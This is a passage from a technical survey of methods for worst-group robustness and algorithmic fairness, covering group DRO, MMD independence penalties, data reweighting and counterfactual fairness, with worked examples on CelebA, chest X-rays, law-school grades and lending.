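*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents SCER, which adds a term to group-robust training. For each label, the term measures how the network's internal features differ between men and women, and penalises the final classifier for relying on that difference. SSA guesses the missing gender labels from a small labelled set and then applies group DRO. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports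 SSA's score alongside those of nine other methods.

SAGE (Luo, Zhao and Liu, September 2026) uses no gender labels, even to choose its settings. It sorts the photographs of each class into clusters of similar images, trains an image generator on the clusters and produces extra pictures for the sparse ones. The clusters matched gender with 98% purity, so the method largely recovered gender without the labels.

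Generative classifiers take a different approach. An ordinary classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given the image, and can stop learning once a shortcut predicts most labels. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, instead train a model of what images with each label look like, and choose the label by Bayes' rule:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\ p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

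To model the whole image, the network has to learn hair as well as gender, but it can still use gender. Only 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men, compared with 48% of the others, so even a perfect generative classifier would count being male as evidence of about 8 to 1 against blond hair. The method makes it more likely that the evidence from the hair itself will outweigh the evidence from gender.

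The results are mixed. All the models in this comparison were trained from scratch. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.2% with ERM to 79.4%. On CelebA it rose from 50.5% to 69.4%, but plain class balancing reached 68.9%. On Civil Comments it rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, while average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%, below the roughly 89% achieved by flagging no comments at all. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that the advantage reverses when the legitimate feature is noisy, as debt would be for predicting default. They also say that running these classifiers currently takes an impractical amount of computation.

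None of the main comparisons by Park and colleagues, Jo and colleagues, or Li and colleagues includes IRM. The differences among the top scores have also become too small to mean much. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for ERM's 47.8%, which implies that the test set has only about 180 blond men. The three best CelebA scores that Park and colleagues list run from 91.0% to 91.4%, a difference of less than one photograph if blond men are still the worst group.

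### What a good score shows

Every method in the table that uses gender labels is given the attribute behind the shortcut. A related attribute can also work. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO still reached 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for gender itself. But someone must first identify a related attribute. If a lender suspects first names and overlooks the neighbourhood index, labels based on first names won't provide that information about the index.

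A model that is robust to gender may still be sensitive to other differences among blond men. Jo and colleagues removed blond men with glasses from the training set and blond men without glasses from the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy dropped from 89.3% to 59.8%, while its average accuracy hardly changed. Their own method also trains against small changes to the features of each case, allowing larger changes in smaller groups. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.4% to 72.1%. A model can easily learn accidental features of a group when it has so few examples.

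Group labels are also used in model selection, which is easy to miss. Idrissi and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training for every method they tested, including ERM. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Differences in selection method may partly explain why ERM's score on the same CelebA task, with the same type of pretrained network, is 47.8% in one paper, 57.6% in another and 79.7% in a third. That spread is several times group DRO's lead over ERM in Idrissi and colleagues' tests.

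Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class is a partial remedy. On CelebA, the model chosen this way scored 5 points lower than the one chosen by the test score itself, while the model chosen by overall accuracy scored 19 points lower. The method probably works because blond people are rare in CelebA and blond men rarer still, so the worst class contains the worst group. It might not reveal a shortcut in a dataset with balanced classes.

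Hair colour is also an unusually easy, low-stakes target. It is normally visible in the photograph, so a model that ignores gender can be accurate for everyone. But a lender's file contains only some of the causes of default. The earlier lender who goes by income alone uses no spurious link, yet approves only 46% of the Black applicants who would repay. This is the rule's worst-group accuracy, and it is lower than the 50% expected from random guessing.

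Worst-group accuracy is also not a fairness criterion. It does limit violations of equalised odds, since if every group's accuracy is at least 91%, error rates for people with the same label can differ by at most 9 points. But a model that is right for exactly 91% of each of the four CelebA groups satisfies equalised odds perfectly and still badly violates sufficiency. Its blond predictions are right 76% of the time for women and 17% for men, because the 9% of non-blond men it misclassifies far outnumber the blond men. Yang and colleagues observed the same tension across real models, where higher worst-group accuracy went with lower precision on the worst class, and they consider this alarming for medical diagnosis. They note that maximising worst-group accuracy does match a known fairness goal, minimax fairness, if the groups are defined by the attribute alone and not by its pairing with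 the label.

Such artificial tests are still useful. In a loan file, a model's poor results for one group could come from selection, biased labels, a real difference in income or simply too few cases. In Waterbirds, the researchers added the backgrounds, so they know that background and bird are related only through the pairing they chose. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz defend synthetic datasets on similar grounds, but also ask for more realistic tasks, such as medical images from different hospitals. A failure is especially informative. If a method cannot ignore gender when classifying hair colour, even with every photograph labelled, a lender has little reason to trust it to ignore proxies that nobody has listed.

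Yang and colleagues found that, on datasets dominated by a spurious correlation, balancing the data only for the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while doing so only for the layers that learn the features lowered it by 0.3 points. ERM had apparently already learned the legitimate features but given them too little weight.

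## Forcing predictions to be independent of group

Another way to stop a model from relying on a protected attribute is to penalise it during training whenever its predictions differ between groups. The training data must include each person's group, but the model doesn't need that information once it is in use. Unlike IRM, this method needs only one data source. The hard part is deciding which difference to penalise. Demographic parity compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, while equalised odds compares only people with the same label. Veitch and colleagues showed in 2021 that the right choice depends on how the link between group and label arose.

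### Which independence the causal graph implies

Their analysis splits the input into three parts. $X_A^{\perp}$ is the part that the attribute $A$ does not affect, $X_Y^{\perp}$ is the part with no direct causal link to the label, and $X_{Y\wedge A}$ is the part with causal links to both. For a lender, if $A$ is sex, these might be debt, first name and income, respectively. The method does not require locating these parts in the data, so it also works for text and images.

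A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $A$ if

$$f(X(a))=f(X(a'))\quad\text{for all } a,a'$$

where $X(a)$ is the input a person would have had if $A$ had been $a$. For a protected attribute this is the same as counterfactual fairness, but the definition covers any attribute. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to the length of a chatbot's answers, which should not sway a model that grades them.

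An invariant predictor can use only $X_A^{\perp}$. Since nobody observes the same person with two values of $A$, a lender cannot train for invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues instead work out which independence condition every invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data.

| Causal structure | What an invariant predictor must satisfy | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the inputs | $f(X)\perp A\mid Y$ | Equalised odds |
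| The inputs cause the label; $A$ and $Y$ may share a common cause, with no selection | $f(X)\perp A$ | Demographic parity |
| The inputs cause the label; selection may link $A$ and $Y$, with no common cause, and the link is purely spurious | $f(X)\perp A\mid Y$ | Equalised odds |

In the earlier selection example, the debt-only rule violates demographic parity in the lender's file, where it flags 62% of men and 38% of women. But selection into the file depended only on sex and outcome, so men and women with the same outcome still have the same distribution of debt. The rule therefore flags 70% of defaulters and 30% of repayers of either sex, which satisfies equalised odds.

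The results reverse when group membership and default share a common cause. Suppose half of a church's members and half of non-members have heavy debts, but many members come from a region where a mine closed. Among non-members, 20% of people with light debts and 60% of those with heavy debts default. Among members, the figures are 40% and 80%. The debt-only rule flags half of each group, so demographic parity holds. Equalised odds fails because the rule flags 75% of the non-members who default but only 67% of the members who default.

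In both examples, a lender who chose the wrong penalty would be punishing a rule that ignores the attribute completely.

Choosing correctly also gives some protection when the data change. Suppose several environments share the same causal relations and overall label rate but differ in the selection or common cause linking $A$ to $Y$. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under the table's conditions, the invariant predictor that is most accurate in training is also the most accurate invariant predictor in every such environment. With a common cause, the link must also be purely spurious, and the common cause must add the same amount to the outcome whatever the other inputs are. The church example meets this last condition, since members' default risk is 20 points higher at either level of debt.

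The theory also assumes that $X_A^{\perp}$ is statistically linked to $A$ only through selection or the label. If the mine closure also pushed people into debt, members would have heavier debts even though religion did not cause them. Demographic parity would then discourage the use of debt. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information in such cases.

### Equal predictions can still depend on group

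These conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. Suppose a lender approves men born in even-numbered months and women born in odd-numbered months. About half of each sex gets a loan, and since birth month is unrelated to default, the same is true among defaulters and among repayers. The rule satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different.

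*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that this problem is general. For a yes-or-no predictor, no number of independence conditions guarantees a minimum share of people whose prediction would stay the same if $A$ changed. An auditor who finds equal approval rates therefore cannot conclude that even one applicant would have received the same decision if their sex were different.

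Their second result is that, when all variables are discrete, the only counterfactually invariant predictors in almost every causal model are those that use just the variables $A$ does not affect. If $A$ affects every input, as some people argue race does, only a constant prediction qualifies. The effects of race on two inputs would cancel out in a combination of them only by an exact numerical coincidence.

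### The discrepancy penalty

Veitch and colleagues enforce independence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, across all functions in a chosen class. With a suitable class, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

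In practice, a program computes it by comparing pairs of cases. It takes a batch of training cases, calculates the model's scores, and measures the similarity of two scores $s$ and $s'$ as

$$k(s,s')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-s')^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for equal scores and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly this happens. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2=\bar k_{00}+\bar k_{11}-2\,\bar k_{01}$$

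where $\bar k_{00}$ and $\bar k_{11}$ are the average similarities within each group and $\bar k_{01}$ is the average similarity between a member of one group and a member of the other.

Suppose two men score 0.2 and 0.4, two women score 0.6 and 0.8, and $h=0.2$. The average similarity is 0.80 within each group, counting each score's similarity to itself, and 0.22 across groups, so $\text{MMD}^2$ is 1.16. If the women's scores drop to 0.3 and 0.5, $\text{MMD}^2$ falls to 0.12. It can also detect differences between groups with the same average score. For example, if both men score 0.3 and the women score 0.1 and 0.5, $\text{MMD}^2$ is 0.35.

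Training then minimises the usual loss plus a constant times the discrepancy. For demographic parity, the penalty compares all men with all women. For equalised odds, it compares men with women separately within each label and adds the results.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on Amazon product reviews, using the language model BERT. In one experiment, they added a meaningless suffix to common words such as "the" and made the suffix correlate with the review's star rating. Reviewers write to explain a rating they already have in mind, so the task is anti-causal and the within-label penalty is the appropriate one. With that penalty, swapping the suffix changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews. The best result with the parity penalty was 2.8%, and a strong parity penalty reduced accuracy.

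They also used a more natural attribute, whether a review was positive or negative, and tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. For predicting whether readers found a review helpful, where the text causes the label, the parity penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. For predicting a product's category, where the label causes the text, it made predictions more sensitive than having no penalty did. Penalties that matched the task's causal structure also improved accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed, but reduced it somewhat on data like the training set. Without a penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance once the link had reversed strongly enough.

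### Weighting the data first

Reading X-rays is an anti-causal task, so it calls for the within-label penalty. But that penalty has to divide each batch by label as well as by sex, which can leave very few patients to compare. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, avoid this by first giving each case the weight

$$u(y,a)=\frac{P(Y=y)\,P(A=a)}{P(Y=y,A=a)}$$

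In the weighted data, men and women are equally likely to be sick. A model that uses only signs of disease therefore satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, so the simpler parity penalty no longer conflicts with accuracy. Makar and colleagues apply the weights to both the loss and the MMD, which they compute on the network's internal features.

They tested this on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, by training models to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs. They removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the women had pneumonia, compared with 10% of the men. With 30% of all patients sick, each healthy woman gets a weight of 7 and each sick woman a weight of 1/3.

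The table gives each model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training method | Sex linked to pneumonia as in training | Sex unrelated to pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Parity penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Within-label penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and parity penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

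The ordinary network is a weak baseline. A model that recognised sex perfectly and ignored the lungs would score about 0.86 in the first column, so a network scoring 0.71 had not even learned the shortcut well. Its results also varied widely over the five runs. Compared with weights alone, which is the fairer baseline, the penalty adds 0.06 when sex is unrelated to pneumonia.

A network can also overfit the penalty, matching the two groups on its training images but not on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore discard any settings that leave a discrepancy significantly different from zero on held-out data, then choose the most accurate of the remaining models. In their bird-photograph experiments, weighting the penalty during training helped most, but this selection step also helped.

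Makar and D'Amour used the same method to study fairness. Their proof that equalised odds protects a model against changes in the sex ratio is short. If $R_{ay}$ is the average loss for patients of sex $a$ with diagnosis $y$, the overall loss is

$$R=\sum_{y}P(Y=y)\big[P(A=0\mid y)\,R_{0y}+P(A=1\mid y)\,R_{1y}\big]$$

Equalised odds for scores makes $R_{0y}=R_{1y}$, so changing the proportions of men and women within a diagnosis does not affect $R$. The most accurate predictor with this stability also provably satisfies equalised odds. The argument assumes that pneumonia looks much the same in both sexes. It would not apply to age and electrocardiograms, for example, because heart conditions look very different in children and adults.

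In their experiment, 90% of the sick patients in training were women and 90% of the healthy ones were men. At test, they varied both figures from 10% to 95%. The ordinary network did best when the test data matched the training data, but its performance fell fastest as the link between sex and illness weakened and reversed. The model with weights and a penalty was the most stable. It also came closer to equalised odds than the model with the within-label penalty, even though that penalty targets equalised odds directly.

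Small samples probably explain this. A batch had 64 patients, of whom about 19 would be sick, including only two men. The within-label penalty therefore relies on two patients to estimate how the network treats sick men. Weighting relies on the same two, and the formula would give each a weight of 6.6, so it can be unstable too. Makar and D'Amour suggest computing the within-label penalty on both training and validation data, and trying the weighted version if the two values differ a lot.

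Without weights, the parity penalty led the network to use sex in reverse. Most of the women in training were sick, so a model that correctly detected lung disease would give women higher scores on average. To equalise the averages, the network had to offset signs of disease with signs of sex. The unweighted model had a smaller parity gap than the weighted one but was less robust, and its predictions still depended on sex, much like the lender's birth-month rule.

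### When balancing the data is enough

Using weights without a penalty is a form of data balancing, like the group balancing that did well on the blond-hair benchmark. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing removes an unwanted dependence if, in the balanced data, $X_A^{\perp}$ contains all the input's information about the label and is independent of $A$ among cases with the same label. The training procedure must also find a predictor that uses only $X_A^{\perp}$.

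They tested four causal structures, three with handwritten digits and one with Amazon reviews. The table shows accuracy after balancing, on test data where the attribute had no link to the label.

| Task | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured noise that depends on the attribute | 88% | 84% |
| Helpfulness of reviews, with altered common words | 58% | 40% |
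| Digits with a second, unbalanced shortcut | 65% | 56% |
| Digits with noise that depends on both label and attribute | 67% | 0% |

Balancing worked well in the first task, where ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 38%. In the third task, the researchers balanced the colour of the noise but not the position of a small green cross, which also correlated with the label. A hospital that balances its scans by sex could similarly miss a link between disease and scanner type.

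In the last task, one colour of noise appeared only when the label and the attribute were both 0. That colour still perfectly predicted label 0 after balancing, so the network kept using it. When the colour depended only on the attribute at test time, the network misclassified every image in one group. Adding a within-label penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy on this task. On the digits with a second shortcut, the same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, apparently because the network then relied entirely on the cross.

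The review task shows why balancing can fail when the inputs cause the label. In the church example, 40% of non-members and 60% of members default. Suppose the lender reweights the file so that half of each group defaults, giving more weight to non-members who defaulted and members who repaid. This removes the link between religion and default but creates one between religion and debt. The share of people with heavy debts was the same in both groups before reweighting, but is now 54% among non-members and 46% among members.

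A parity penalty applied after balancing would discourage the model from using debt. Schrouff and colleagues saw this kind of interference in the review task, where a medium penalty made accuracy more stable when they trained on the original data but less stable when they trained on balanced data. A lender with this causal structure should therefore apply the penalty to the original file without balancing it.

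On CelebA's blond-hair task, balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, well below the average of 84%. A within-label penalty on the original data reduced the equalised-odds gap to 0.001, but worst-group accuracy was 15%. The gap can be small even when the model does badly on both groups. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that some other attribute also links gender and hair colour in these photographs.

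### The price of demographic parity

When groups differ in how often they have the outcome, no method can achieve both demographic parity and perfect accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, give the minimum cost. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the two groups' outcome rates, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ the shares of each group that the model gets wrong. Under demographic parity,

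$$e_0+e_1\ \ge\ |\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another would default, and the lender refuses the same share $r$ of both. If $r$ is 20%, the lender must approve defaulters who make up at least 10% of the first group and refuse repayers who make up at least 10% of the second. If $r$ is 10%, it can judge everyone in the second group correctly, but it must approve at least two-thirds of the defaulters in the first. Whatever $r$ is, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one is 10% or more.

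This loss of accuracy can be hard to see in the overall error rate. If the group with the 10% default rate makes up only 5% of applicants, a lender could refuse 30% of both groups and make errors on only 1% of applicants. All of those errors would be in the smaller group, where the lender would wrongly refuse one person in five.

For a less accurate model, the bound matters less than the unequal treatment of people with the same outcome. Suppose a model refuses 80% of defaulters and 20% of repayers in both groups. Its error rate is 20% in each group, so the two rates sum to 40 points, twice the minimum. But it refuses 38% of the first group and 26% of the second. That 12-point gap is the difference in default rates between the groups multiplied by the difference in refusal rates between defaulters and repayers, $0.2\times(0.8-0.2)$. To close it, the lender has to treat defaulters, repayers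 or both differently depending on their group. If it changes the refusal rates for defaulters and repayers by the same amount, the equalised-odds gap is 12 points.

### Seven tests of removing group information

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, measured these drawbacks on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They compared ordinary training with training that makes the model's internal features independent of group, either fully or within each label class. Full independence means the features have the same distribution in every group, which implies demographic parity, while independence within each label class implies equalised odds.

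They removed half of the positive cases from the group that already had fewer, to create a large difference in outcome rates. They then trained with fair normalising flows, which removed group information better than the alternatives they tried. Each cell below lists the results for ordinary training, full independence and within-class independence, in that order.

| Task | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Calibration gap |
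|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.04, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.23, 0.15 |
| Dutch census | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 | 0.22, 0.44, 0.23 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 | 0.43, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.23, 0.55, 0.29 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.08, 0.11, 0.09 |
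| COMPAS | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.13, 0.24, 0.20 |
| X-ray, oedema | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.15, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.10, 0.07 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.07, 0.05 |

The calibration gap is the difference between groups in how far the average score misses the actual outcome rate. On the Dutch data, making predictions fully independent of group almost eliminated the parity gap, but the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The ordinary model had treated people with the same outcome almost equally across groups, so full independence created most of the equalised-odds gap.

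Full independence did less harm on the X-ray tasks, where it lowered AUROC by only 0.01 and roughly halved the equalised-odds gap. The within-class results suggest why. Within-class independence gives people with the same label similar predictions, so the remaining parity gap mostly reflects the difference in outcome rates between groups. This remaining gap is 0.27 on the Dutch data but only 0.05 for oedema. To remove it, a model must treat people with the same label differently. The equalised-odds gaps under full independence are close to these figures, at 0.31 on the Dutch data and 0.05 for oedema. The match is similar for COMPAS and enlarged hearts but poor on the other three datasets, so this explanation is only partial.

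Making predictions independent of group within each outcome class usually reduces accuracy only slightly. It lowered AUROC by at most 0.03 and reduced the equalised-odds gap in every task except Communities & Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 cases in the relevant class. But it worsened calibration in all seven tasks, most on Adult. This is expected because equalised odds generally conflicts with calibration when outcome rates differ between groups.

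Equalised odds has a practical advantage when outcome rates change. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that it still holds on new data if the outcome rate in each group changes but, within each group, the features of people with a given outcome do not. Parikh and colleagues tested this by training models on data with equal outcome rates across groups, then widening the difference in rates in the test data. The parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 in models trained for full independence, while the equalised-odds gap stayed small in models trained for within-class independence, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

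Within-class independence can still erase medically useful differences. If sick women in a dataset tend to have more severe disease than sick men, matching the two groups' features gives a severely ill woman the same features as a less ill man. A yes-or-no label does not record severity, so equal error rates would not reveal the problem.

No method removed all the group information. When the methods aimed for full independence, a separate classifier could still identify the group from the features, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data and 0.62 to 0.64 on the X-rays (down from 0.98). Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods removed only some of this information. They recommend avoiding full independence unless outcome rates are nearly equal across groups, and keeping only as much group information as accurate prediction requires.

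## Counterfactual fairness

An independence penalty can equalise approval rates between men and women even when every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different, as with the lender who decided by birth month. Counterfactual fairness rules this out because it compares each person's decision with the one they would have received in another group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the criterion and a way to train for it. The method requires more knowledge than IRM or an independence penalty, because the analyst has to specify how the protected attribute affects the other inputs.

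### From a causal model to a prediction

Let $U$ be a person's background variables, meaning the causes of their features that the protected attribute $A$ does not affect. Write $\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)$ for the prediction that someone with background $U$ would receive as a member of group $a$. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

$$P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\big)=P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\big)$$

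for every prediction $y$, all features $x$ and all groups $a$ and $a'$. Both sides condition on the features and group the person really has, because these are the evidence about $U$. Only the group in the subscript changes.

One of Kusner and colleagues' examples concerns car insurance. Members of one group and aggressive drivers are both more likely to drive red cars. Aggression causes accidents, but group membership does not. Suppose the equations are $X=A+U$ and $Y=2U$, where $X$ is a taste for red cars, $U$ is aggression, $Y$ is the expected cost of accidents, and $A$ is 1 or 0. If a customer has $A=1$ and $X=3$, we can infer that $U=3-1=2$. Changing $A$ to 0 while keeping $U$ fixed changes $X$ to 2. A counterfactually fair predictor must therefore make the same prediction for $(A=0,X=2)$ as for $(A=1,X=3)$.

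A regression on $X$ alone fails this test. If the groups are equally large and $U$ has variance 1, its slope is 1.6, so the customer pays 1.6 more than she would have paid in the other group. A regression on both inputs gives $2(X-A)$, so her price is 4 in either group. In this example, the insurer makes its prices unfair by withholding $A$ from the model. To use the regression on both inputs, the insurer needs to know each customer's group when it sets a price, unlike a lender that trains with an independence penalty.

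Ordinary regression on both inputs happens to be fair in this example because only $U$ affects accidents. Kusner and colleagues show that it is no longer fair if $X$ or $A$ also affects the outcome. Their general method is to estimate $U$ for everyone in the training data, then train any predictor on $U$ and on the features that $A$ does not affect.

They describe three levels of assumption. At Level 1, the analyst uses only observed features that $A$ does not affect, which often leaves very few. At Level 2, the analyst assumes that hidden causes exist, such as ability, and estimates their likely values from the observed features. At Level 3, the analyst assumes that each feature is an exact function of its causes plus an error, computes the error and uses it as an input.

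### The law-school example

Kusner and colleagues tested the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting each student's first-year average grade from their entrance exam (LSAT) score and earlier grade-point average (GPA). They believed that race and sex affect all three measures, so they could use neither input under Level 1.

Their Level 2 graph has arrows from race and sex to GPA, LSAT and first-year grade. A hidden variable called knowledge, $K$, points to the same three, and nothing points to $K$. With $R$ for race, $S$ for sex and $F$ for first-year grade, the equations are

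$$\text{GPA}\sim N(b_G+w_G^KK+w_G^RR+w_G^SS,\ \sigma_G),\qquad \text{LSAT}\sim\text{Poisson}\big(e^{\,b_L+w_L^KK+w_L^RR+w_L^SS}\big)$$

$$F\sim N(w_F^KK+w_F^RR+w_F^SS,\ 1),\qquad K\sim N(0,1)$$

A program fits the weights and estimates each student's $K$, and a regression then predicts the first-year grade from $K$ alone.

At Level 3, the analyst predicts GPA and LSAT from race and sex, without $K$, and uses the residuals as inputs to the predictor. Suppose the fitted equation gives an average GPA of 3.2 for White women and 3.0 for Black women. A White woman with a 3.6 and a Black woman with a 3.4 both have a residual of 0.4, so the predictor treats their GPAs as equal.

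Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) later repeated the exercise in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. The table gives the root mean squared error of each predictor in both studies.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error, 2017 | Error, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 | 0.881 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 | 0.933 |
| Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 | 0.936 |
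| Level 3 | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 | 0.908 |

In the original study, counterfactual fairness raised the error by 5% to 6% compared with the full model. To check the two ordinary predictors for fairness, Kusner and colleagues simulated students from the Level 2 model, once with their actual race and sex and once with one of these switched. Switching race shifted both predictors' results, but switching sex made little difference because the fitted effects of sex on GPA and LSAT were small.

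That check assumes the Level 2 graph is true. Kusner and colleagues defend this as normal practice for a new method, but it cannot show whether the graph describes real students. Rosenblatt and Witter used the data to test whether the inferred background variables are independent of race and sex, in which case they should have the same distribution in every group. The estimates of $K$ passed ($p=0.95$), but the LSAT residuals clearly failed ($p\approx3\times10^{-18}$). Subtracting a group average makes the averages match, but the medians and spread can still differ. Level 3's lower error may therefore come partly from information about race and sex that remained in the residuals.

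### Mediated effects and chosen paths

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of the protected attribute on the inputs, including effects that legitimately help predict the outcome. Suppose White applicants earn \$55,000 on average and Black applicants \$45,000, the groups are equally large, and race shifts everyone's income by exactly \$10,000. For applicants of either race, the risk of default is 20% at an income of \$50,000 and falls by half a percentage point for each extra \$1,000.

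Suppose a Black applicant and a White applicant each earn \$50,000. Both have a 20% risk. The Black applicant earns \$5,000 more than their group's average and the White applicant \$5,000 less, so the fair predictor assigns them risks of 17.5% and 22.5%, respectively. Average predicted risk is 20% in both groups, although the true averages are 22.5% for Black applicants and 17.5% for White applicants.

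Kusner and colleagues intend this result. They argue that if people default partly because they are punished for something outside their control, then even a perfect forecast of default is an unfair basis for a loan. Silva, one of those colleagues, returned to the difficulty in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), asking whether a lender helps applicants by understating a real risk. Silva answers that this depends on who bears the cost of failure. Governments or charities could share it, and a lender could still use the ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases. A training method cannot provide those remedies, and without them an applicant whose risk the model understates could end up with a debt they cannot repay.

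Someone who considers income a legitimate basis for a decision can instead remove only the protected attribute's unfair effects. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) requires the prediction to match the one a person would have received if their protected attribute had been different along the unfair causal paths only. If every path counts as unfair, this becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness.

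Suppose a lender regards the effect of sex on savings as unfair, but accepts that men and women ask for loans of different sizes. With $A=1$ for women, $M$ for savings, $L$ for loan size and $Y$ for risk, let

$$M=-2A+\varepsilon_M,\qquad L=-A-M+\varepsilon_L,\qquad Y=0.4A-0.5M+0.3L+\varepsilon_Y$$

A woman with savings $M=3$ and loan size $L=5$ has a predicted risk score of 0.4. To correct it, the lender infers her error terms and recomputes her savings as if she were a man, which gives 5. With those savings she would have asked for a loan of 3, because the direct effect of sex on loan size is still computed for a woman. Without the direct effect of sex on risk, her score is $-0.5\times5+0.3\times3=-1.6$. The correction is 2.0 points for every woman. Full counterfactual fairness would also take away the 0.3 points that women gain by asking for smaller loans.

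This approach keeps each person's own savings and loan size in the calculation. Earlier path-specific methods lost that information, either by averaging over the affected features or by cancelling one out of the prediction.

Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on the Berkeley admissions records of 4,526 applicants, after adding direct discrimination against women to the data. Predictions from sex and department were 71.6% accurate, and predictions using only the effect of department were 67.9% accurate. Their method was 67.1% accurate, so it lost little legitimate information.

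The results were less clear on US census data, where the aim was to predict income without the direct effect of sex or its effect through marital status. An earlier method that constrained the unfair effect had reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Early in training, Chiappa and Gillam's model was 81.7% accurate after correction, but the background variable it had inferred for marital status still differed sharply between men and women. A penalty on that difference shrank it by a factor of about 200, and accuracy dropped to 79.4%. With still more training, accuracy fell to 74.0%, no better than a dummy classifier. The early accuracy was therefore high partly because the correction had not yet worked.

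### Three biases and the criteria that match them

Anthis and Veitch worked out which group criterion a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies in the biased data a lender holds. They assume that the link between the label and group $A$ is purely spurious and that nothing in the model causes $A$. The fair predictor then uses only the inputs that $A$ does not affect.

| Source of bias | How group connects to those inputs and the label | Matching criterion |
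|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | Group affects the recorded label but has no link to the inputs | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Group is linked to the inputs only through the label | Equalised odds |
| Selection on predictors | Group is linked to the label only through the inputs | Calibration by group |

The earlier example of a file with too many men who defaulted involved selection on the label. Selection can also act on predictors. In the same population, half of each sex have heavy debts, which raise the risk of default from 30% to 70%. If half of the women with heavy debts go to another bank, 50% of the men in this lender's file have heavy debts but only 33% of the women do. The debt-only rule flags these people, so demographic parity fails. Equalised odds also fails, because the rule catches 70% of the men who default but 54% of the women who do. The scores are still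 calibrated, because a given level of debt means the same risk for either sex.

Anthis and Veitch call each match an equivalence, meaning that meeting the criterion also guarantees counterfactual fairness. This guarantee depends on an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly, as they do in the birth-month rule. A training penalty encourages such cancellations. The X-ray network, for example, offset signs of disease with signs of sex. The assumption is therefore least reliable when a lender trains a model to meet the criterion. Silva names Anthis and Veitch's paper as one that readers should check for gaps of this kind.

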